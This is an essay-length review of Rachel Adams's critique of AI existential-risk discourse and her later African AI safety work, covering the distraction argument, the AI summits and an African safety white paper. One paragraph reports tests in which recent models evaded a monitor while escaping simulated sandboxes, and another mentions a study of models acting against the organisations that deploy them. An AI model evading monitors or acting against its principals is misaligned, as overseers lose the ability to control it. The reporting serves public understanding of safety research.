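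- **Policy.** President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, who had warned about existential risk diverting resources, called it "quite comprehensive".
- **Searches.** Google searches for people and organisations working on present harms were mostly as common after the burst of extinction coverage in spring 2023 as before it, or more so. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in interest in copyright and a rise of 0.3 in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero.
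- **Followers.** Well-known critics of present harms gained followers on Twitter at least as fast as before.
- **Funding.** The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept making large grants to groups such as the Algorithmic Justice League. On the day the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms.
- **Environmentalism.** People rarely complain that climate change distracts from habitat loss. The author thought this parallel weaker than it looks, because few environmentalists care only about present damage.

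None of this is strong evidence, as the author acknowledged. Searches and followers measure fame, the period was only a few months, and nobody knows what the foundations would have given if the extinction statement had never appeared. Later events have also weakened the evidence on policy. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, both its measures on bias and its reporting rules for the most powerful models ended. It is hard to blame that on one cause distracting from the other.

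Hoes and Gilardi (2025) provide newer and better evidence in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments in 2024, they showed some of their 10,800 American and British participants five news items about existential risk. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated what AI could do, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

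Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group thought more likely than catastrophe. In one experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not reappear in the next, larger experiment.

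The experiments make it hard to argue that frightening headlines distract people from present harms. However, they measured what people thought just after reading, and none of the participants came from the majority world. The distraction argument is also largely about money and officials' time. In Adams's own index, rules on safety grew quickly in the two years after Bletchley, but national frameworks also came to cover more topics overall, so safety apparently did not crowd out everything else. Many of those frameworks are non-binding, though, and may have required little attention from governments.

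A more recent version of the argument is closer to Adams's concerns. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites Meredith Whittaker and Shoshana Zuboff, two critics of the technology industry, for the view that talk of a superintelligent takeover diverts regulators from the concentration of economic and computing power. Counting the actions competition authorities took before and after 2023 would be more useful here than opinion surveys, which can't test this view.

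### Who had a say at the summits

The distraction argument is stronger at a summit, because ministers have only a day or two. At Bletchley, only one of the four roundtables on risk dealt with effects on society. The British hosts replied that other international bodies were already working on the wider harms. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also describes Bletchley as a complement to work at the United Nations, the OECD and the G20. But most OECD members are rich countries. Inkstick's *Pitting existential risks against near-term AI risks is a false dichotomy* lists the OECD, the G7 and the British summit among the bodies that had a disproportionate influence on the debate, and prefers the United Nations.

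Few African countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, but China, India, Indonesia and Brazil did, so the signatories governed well over half of the world's people. The majority world was represented at the summit, but Britain had chosen the subject beforehand. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* describes a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" among those present about what the problem was.

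The agenda widened quickly. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, shared the chair with India and gave much of the programme to jobs, culture and AI in the public interest. The closing statement made narrowing digital divides a priority. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, and Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity. The AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the series to take place in the majority world. Brookings' *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, written before the Delhi summit, describes the Indian prime minister's aim as "democratizing AI" to solve real-world problems. The criticism is therefore largely out of date as a complaint about what the summits discuss.

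Adams's critique is less dated when read as a complaint about how governments define safety. At the United Nations' first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General António Guterres argued that if countries agree on how to test AI, safety will spread with the technology. In *Why the global AI safety agenda cannot see African harms*, Orembo (2026) objects that this assumes countries already agree on what safety is. She writes that the agenda is increasingly "measuring one category of risk while overlooking others". Orembo works at Research ICT Africa, Adams's former employer.

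Giving African governments more say would not necessarily bring more attention to present harms. Their own declaration on AI, from a 2025 summit in Kigali, stressed development and gave comparatively little attention to systemic risk, according to Brookings. Like companies, governments that want investment have reasons to play down the dangers of AI.

### Whether the danger is real

AI might still escape human control even if all three criticisms were correct. An AI system is no safer because a company exaggerates the danger for profit, newspapers neglect bias, or a summit leaves out most of Africa. A company's motives are a good reason to discount its claims, but then one has to look at independent tests to judge the danger.

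Participants at the Bletchley summit thought the AI systems of 2023 were easy enough to control. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also found that when models were told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent ones evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did. These findings don't establish a probability of extinction, and Osborne and Barez (2026) argue in *Expert Comment* that researchers urgently need better ways to measure the safety of advanced AI.

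If the danger is real, poorer countries have their own reasons to worry about it. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) made this case a month after Adams's book came out. Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, an African research group on AI safety. The paper defines "highly capable AI" as systems that can do economically valuable work at least as well as people and pursue long-term goals with little supervision. Abungu and colleagues expected the leading models to reach that level in five to ten years. One of their examples of an AI agent acting on its own was a program that ordered a pizza, and agents have become much more capable since.

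They describe six dangers, all of which would be worse where institutions are weak. Countries could lose offshored work, as Adams also describes, and AI in robots could later extend those losses to factories. Armed conflict could become deadlier in regions that already have the most of it. Africa had around 31 conflicts involving states in 2020. Repressive governments could become harder to remove, people could face manipulation on a new scale, and dominant cultures could crowd out others even more. Finally, nobody has found a foolproof way to make the most advanced models act in line with human values, and failure could cost many lives, "possibly up to human extinction".

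Adams could accept most of this list without changing her mind about empire. The first five dangers are largely her own concerns, made worse by more powerful machines. Permanent dictatorship could count as an existential risk if it spread worldwide. *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* also describes how the slow loss of human oversight in countries with weak regulators could lead to catastrophe. Some of these countries already use AI for surveillance. Leaving Africans out of the discussion could therefore cause safety researchers to miss part of the risk they are trying to reduce.

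Abungu and colleagues' argument is weak on what poorer countries can do. They say that a general concern about AI "will not suffice", and want everyone who cares about people in the Global South to use whatever influence they have over how companies develop these systems. But a government that can't afford its own data centre has little to bargain with, and the paper needs an answer to this problem, which Adams describes.

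## Adams's work on AI safety since the book

Nine months after her book came out, Adams put her name to a paper that includes existential risk in its definition of AI safety. She has since helped set up an AI safety research hub in Cape Town and taken a post at Cambridge, in an institute that also houses a centre for the study of existential risk. Most of what she and her colleagues have written about safety concerns the harms described in the book, so these steps may not mean she has changed her mind.

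### The white paper

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, August 2025) describes the risks that AI poses in Africa and proposes a plan for dealing with them. Samuel Segun, a senior researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, led the work. Seven of the paper's 25 authors are from the Center. The others include Matthew Smith of Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds the Center, and Cecil Abungu, who had urged poorer countries to worry about highly capable AI.

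They define AI safety as a scientific field that deals with the "security, ethical, socioeconomic, environmental, technical, and existential risks and harms" of frontier models. Later they call it a "socio-technical discourse" about threats to humanity and the environment. Together, these descriptions could include extinction and almost any other large harm. They also say the risks of frontier models are universal but unequally distributed, and cite Adams's book on the latter point.

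They warn that with powerful governments concentrating on the technical side of safety, the world may overlook AI's social and economic effects, to which Africa is more vulnerable. This is probably the closest Adams has come in print to the distraction argument. It is a mild version, because the distraction is technical work in general rather than the fear of extinction.

Segun and colleagues take their three categories of risk from the International AI Safety Report 2025, which grew out of the scientific review agreed at Bletchley. Malicious use means deliberate harm. For example, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to generate comments meant to influence Ghana's presidential election, and OpenAI banned its accounts. Malfunction covers systems that fail, perhaps because developers trained them mostly on European and American data or because the electricity goes off during a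 diagnosis. Systemic risks, such as job losses and electronic waste, come from AI's wider effects on society. Kenya has almost two million digital workers, by an industry association's count, and foreign firms may soon automate many such jobs. Only 11 African countries had national rules on electronic waste.

Much of this could have come from Adams's book. The evidence is uneven. To show what manipulation of public opinion can do, the paper cites attacks on health workers during the 2018–2020 Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which happened before chatbots could write convincing propaganda. The attacks show how dangerous false rumours can be, but not how much AI adds to the danger.

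### How many African countries were acting on safety

Segun and colleagues report that researchers found some evidence of "concrete activity" to make AI safe, accurate or reliable in just 11 (26.8%) of the 41 African countries in the first edition of Adams's index. The evidence dates from November 2021 to November 2023.

The word "concrete" overstates some of this activity. Kenya was the only country with evidence under all three of the index's pillars, and the main example is a digital masterplan that calls for a future AI plan to ensure safety. Ghana's government was still working on a framework. But the data were almost two years old when the paper came out, so the figure leaves out the African Union's AI strategy and South Africa's draft policy, both from 2024.

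The figure for Africa is close to the worldwide one. The same edition of the index found that 38 of 138 countries worldwide (27.5%) had taken steps on safety. If the researchers counted both figures in the same way, African countries were about as likely as others to have taken such steps. But Africa had the lowest average score on this theme, so the steps its countries took were probably more limited.

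### The five-point plan

Segun and colleagues want governments to base AI policy on human rights, with strong legal safeguards and a say for affected communities. They also want more public education about AI, through free online courses, school lessons and media campaigns. Their other three proposals would need new institutions or systems.

The most ambitious proposal is an African AI Safety Institute. It would test locally developed models, study regional risks and seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. Less than 1% of the world's supercomputers are in Africa, which makes it hard for African groups to run the automated tests that many safety institutes rely on. This connects the book's argument about ownership to safety, because a country without computing power has to rely on others to judge whether a model is dangerous.

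The authors also propose an early-warning system to look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio. Developers would check it against benchmarks, or standard sets of tests, in more than 25 African languages. Existing safety research has largely ignored many of these languages, so the benchmarks could be useful well beyond this system.

The monitoring is riskier. Segun and colleagues point out that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition, but don't say who would run a system that watches people's messages. EthicsLab's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025), an account of a talk in which Segun previewed the plan, raises the same problem and asks how anyone could build such tools without reinforcing surveillance.

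Finally, the African Union would hold an annual forum on AI safety and security for all 55 member states, with a mandate of at least ten years. The Union's own strategy, which Adams helped to draft, already calls for an annual conference on the subject. The forum would go further by publishing a yearly report on risks and incidents and negotiating with technology companies on behalf of the whole continent.

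Poorer countries lack bargaining power, a problem that Abungu's earlier paper left unsolved. Collective negotiation is a partial answer because 55 governments together can offer or withhold access to a large market, but they would first have to stop competing with one another for the same investments. The authors give no costs for any of the five proposals.

### What the paper leaves out

In the part of the white paper headed "Risks of militarization, abuse and loss of control", Segun and colleagues discuss drones that might kill civilians, extremists who might hijack military AI, private contractors such as the Wagner Group, and terrorists who use open-source models for propaganda. These are serious dangers, but in nearly all of them the wrong people control the AI. They do not discuss a system that escapes human control altogether.

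They come no closer to it elsewhere. They explain alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend, only in a footnote. In another footnote they cite Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which is about models acting against the organisations that use them, but they use it to support a claim that today's language models are unlikely to overcome their problems with reliability. They also distinguish immediate risks from remote ones, which they describe as "potentially catastrophic", but never use the distinction again.

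The omission is surprising because the International AI Safety Report treats loss of control as a type of malfunction, along with unreliability and bias. Segun and colleagues discuss the other two under that heading but leave out loss of control. They may have thought other researchers had covered it well enough, and a paper about Africa doesn't have to repeat everything. But they also argue that frontier risks are universal and that Africans should help decide how the world handles them. An African minister preparing for a safety summit would learn almost nothing from the paper about one of the main dangers on the agenda.

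### From the paper to the African Hub

The Center discussed the paper at a webinar on 9 September 2025, the first of three on the big debates about AI. Human control was more prominent in the publicity than in the paper. The Global Center on AI Governance's *How Should Africa Respond to the Growing Power of Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (2025) begins with the question of whether AI could override human control, and repeats Geoffrey Hinton's remark that the risk is between 1% and 99%. But the main conclusions listed afterwards included that safety goes beyond fears of "superintelligence", and that countries without safety standards could lose access to global markets.

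The webinar also covered biological weapons, which the white paper does not mention. Darlington Akogo of minoHealth AI Labs had prompted an AI agent called Moremi Bio, with no safety guardrails, to design toxic substances. According to Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety*, he warned that someone could already use such technology to design biological agents "that none of us are prepared for".

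The experiment shows an African developer finding a possible route to catastrophe in his own work, which makes it harder to dismiss such risks as a preoccupation of rich countries. It doesn't show that an attack is likely, because designing a toxin on a computer is a long way from making and releasing one. Scott Timcke of Research ICT Africa, another author of the white paper, argued at the same event that "AI safety without justice is just safety for some".

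On 28 September 2025 the Center and the University of Cape Town launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security. Canada's IDRC and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office fund it through their AI4D programme. According to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*, the hub is the programme's twelfth lab in sub-Saharan Africa and the first on policy and governance.

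Adams leads the Hub with Jonathan Shock, interim director of the university's AI Initiative and a co-author of the paper. *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety* (Julius, 2025) quotes Shock as saying that much of the world's safety work has focused on existential risks, which he called "important", but that the effects of AI on peace and security in African societies had received far less attention. His examples were disinformation during elections, surveillance and the labour market. In AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025), Adams spoke about the need to understand the risks and then address them "in ways that work with the resources that we have".

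The AI4D announcement defines safety more narrowly than the white paper does, as technical solutions that make AI systems reliable and safe, but the Hub's work is broader. According to the Global Center on AI Governance, a major current project examines the harm that AI does to women and girls "through a decolonial feminist lens". Researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" and are compiling a register of these harms.

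The Hub will also produce tools for detecting risks in several African languages and train students and policymakers, according to the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. These published plans don't include testing whether an AI system would evade or resist human control. The Hub could grow into the institute the white paper proposed, but so far it has taken on the parts of that institute's work that need the least computing power.

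### Red lines and a global commons

The Center's African Observatory on Responsible AI also sent the United Nations a submission for its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, after consulting experts across Africa. The submission sorts risks into four groups taken from the African Union's strategy, and loss of control and extinction are not among them. The groups are harm to the environment, "system level" risks such as damage to democracy, structural risks such as cyberattacks and job losses, and threats to African values.

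Some of the proposals would still help against those dangers. The Observatory wants "red lines" based on human rights, ideally in a global convention, and enforceable minimum standards for developing and using AI. It also wants procedures for withdrawing AI tools that fail to respect people's rights, and better evidence on how frontier models perform in the Global South. A regulator that can order a company to withdraw a discriminatory system has some of the powers it would need to stop a dangerous one. The submission doesn't deal with the different problem of stopping a system that actively resisted.

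The Observatory also calls for a global fund to build computing capacity in the Global South, particularly in fragile states. In her UN Geneva interview, Adams went further and argued for treating AI infrastructure as a "Global Commons". A commons is a resource, such as a fishery or pasture, that many people share under common rules. A fund would help poorer countries buy computing power, whereas a commons would presumably give them some right to use what already exists.

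That would address the book's complaint about ownership more directly than regional data centres would, but it would be much harder. Private companies own most of the advanced chips, and computing time used by one user is unavailable to others. Governments would therefore have to buy capacity or compel its owners to share it, then agree on who could use it and for what.

Whether the commons made AI safer would also depend on those rules, which Adams has yet to spell out publicly. Segun and colleagues worry that armed groups will exploit open-source models, and wider access to powerful computers could create similar opportunities. But a commons with good rules would allow African researchers to test frontier models for themselves.

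### The appointment at Cambridge

In January 2026 the University of Cambridge appointed Adams research professor and executive director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which studies the effects of AI on society. The Institute for Technology and Humanity, which includes the centre, said she would do the job while Stephen Cave, the centre's academic director, co-directed the institute. Adams remains chief executive of the Global Center on AI Governance.

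The University of Cambridge advertised the job as a one-year post at 60% of full time, starting on 1 January 2026 and open only to people already working there (*Research Professor and Executive Director (Part Time, Temporary Cover) Internal Secondment Opportunity*). The institute's announcement gives no end date, but if the advertised terms applied to Adams, her appointment runs until the end of December 2026.

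The Institute for Technology and Humanity also houses the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and its *People* page lists Adams next to the centre's director, Sonja Amadae. Sharing an institute is little evidence of anyone's opinions. Adams already knew people in the field, since Abungu was an affiliate of the centre before they wrote the white paper together. Adams's statement on the appointment said she wanted to help ensure that AI's future "is shaped in the public interest", and did not mention existential risk.

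### Has Adams changed her mind?

The main evidence that Adams has changed her mind is the word "existential" in a definition in the white paper. That is weak evidence of her own beliefs, because the paper has 25 authors, a colleague led the work, and the authors don't develop the idea further. Adams also had no clear earlier position to abandon. Her interest in safety isn't new, since her index and the African Union's strategy both covered it in 2024.

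Adams takes a similar position in her more recent writing. In her message for the Center's 2025/2026 annual report, she describes the growth of its work on AI safety and what safety means "in African contexts". The dangers she writes about are inequality, weak public infrastructure and exclusion from markets and legal remedies, rather than extinction or loss of control.

Money and policy explain more of the work on safety. After Bletchley, African researchers who wanted to influence governments had good reason to talk about safety. *Strategic Geopolitical Competition and Africa's AI Future* (Okolo 2026) describes foreign aid, development agencies and global debates on AI safety as strong influences on African work. The Hub's British and Canadian funders had made safety a priority, and one of them employs an author of the white paper. The argument that safety standards protect access to markets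 was also likely to appeal to African governments.

Funding probably explains why the Center expanded its safety work when it did, but not why so much of that work resembles the book. The same funders had supported the Center's human rights work for years, and the Hub's project on harm to women and girls is unlikely to have been designed to please people worried about extinction.

The evidence suggests that "AI safety" has widened in Adams's work to include what she already cared about. The white paper includes jobs, languages, foreign ownership, surveillance and electronic waste among its safety risks. Even when staff at the Global Center on AI Governance write about superintelligence, they may soon return to these concerns. The Center's *Development Knowledge Politics and Imagining the Future of AI in Africa* explains the idea that machines might exceed human abilities in virtually every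 field, then turns to the environmental implications of the AI race.

Widening the term "safety" creates problems for both sides. At Segun's talk, Jantina de Vries asked whether ethics loses its critical edge once people treat it as part of safety. A government could prevent harm without achieving justice, for example by meeting every safety standard while the profits still went abroad. The problem for people who worry about extinction is that a government could open a safety institute, fill it with useful work on deepfakes and job losses, and never test whether anyone can still switch off the most powerful systems.
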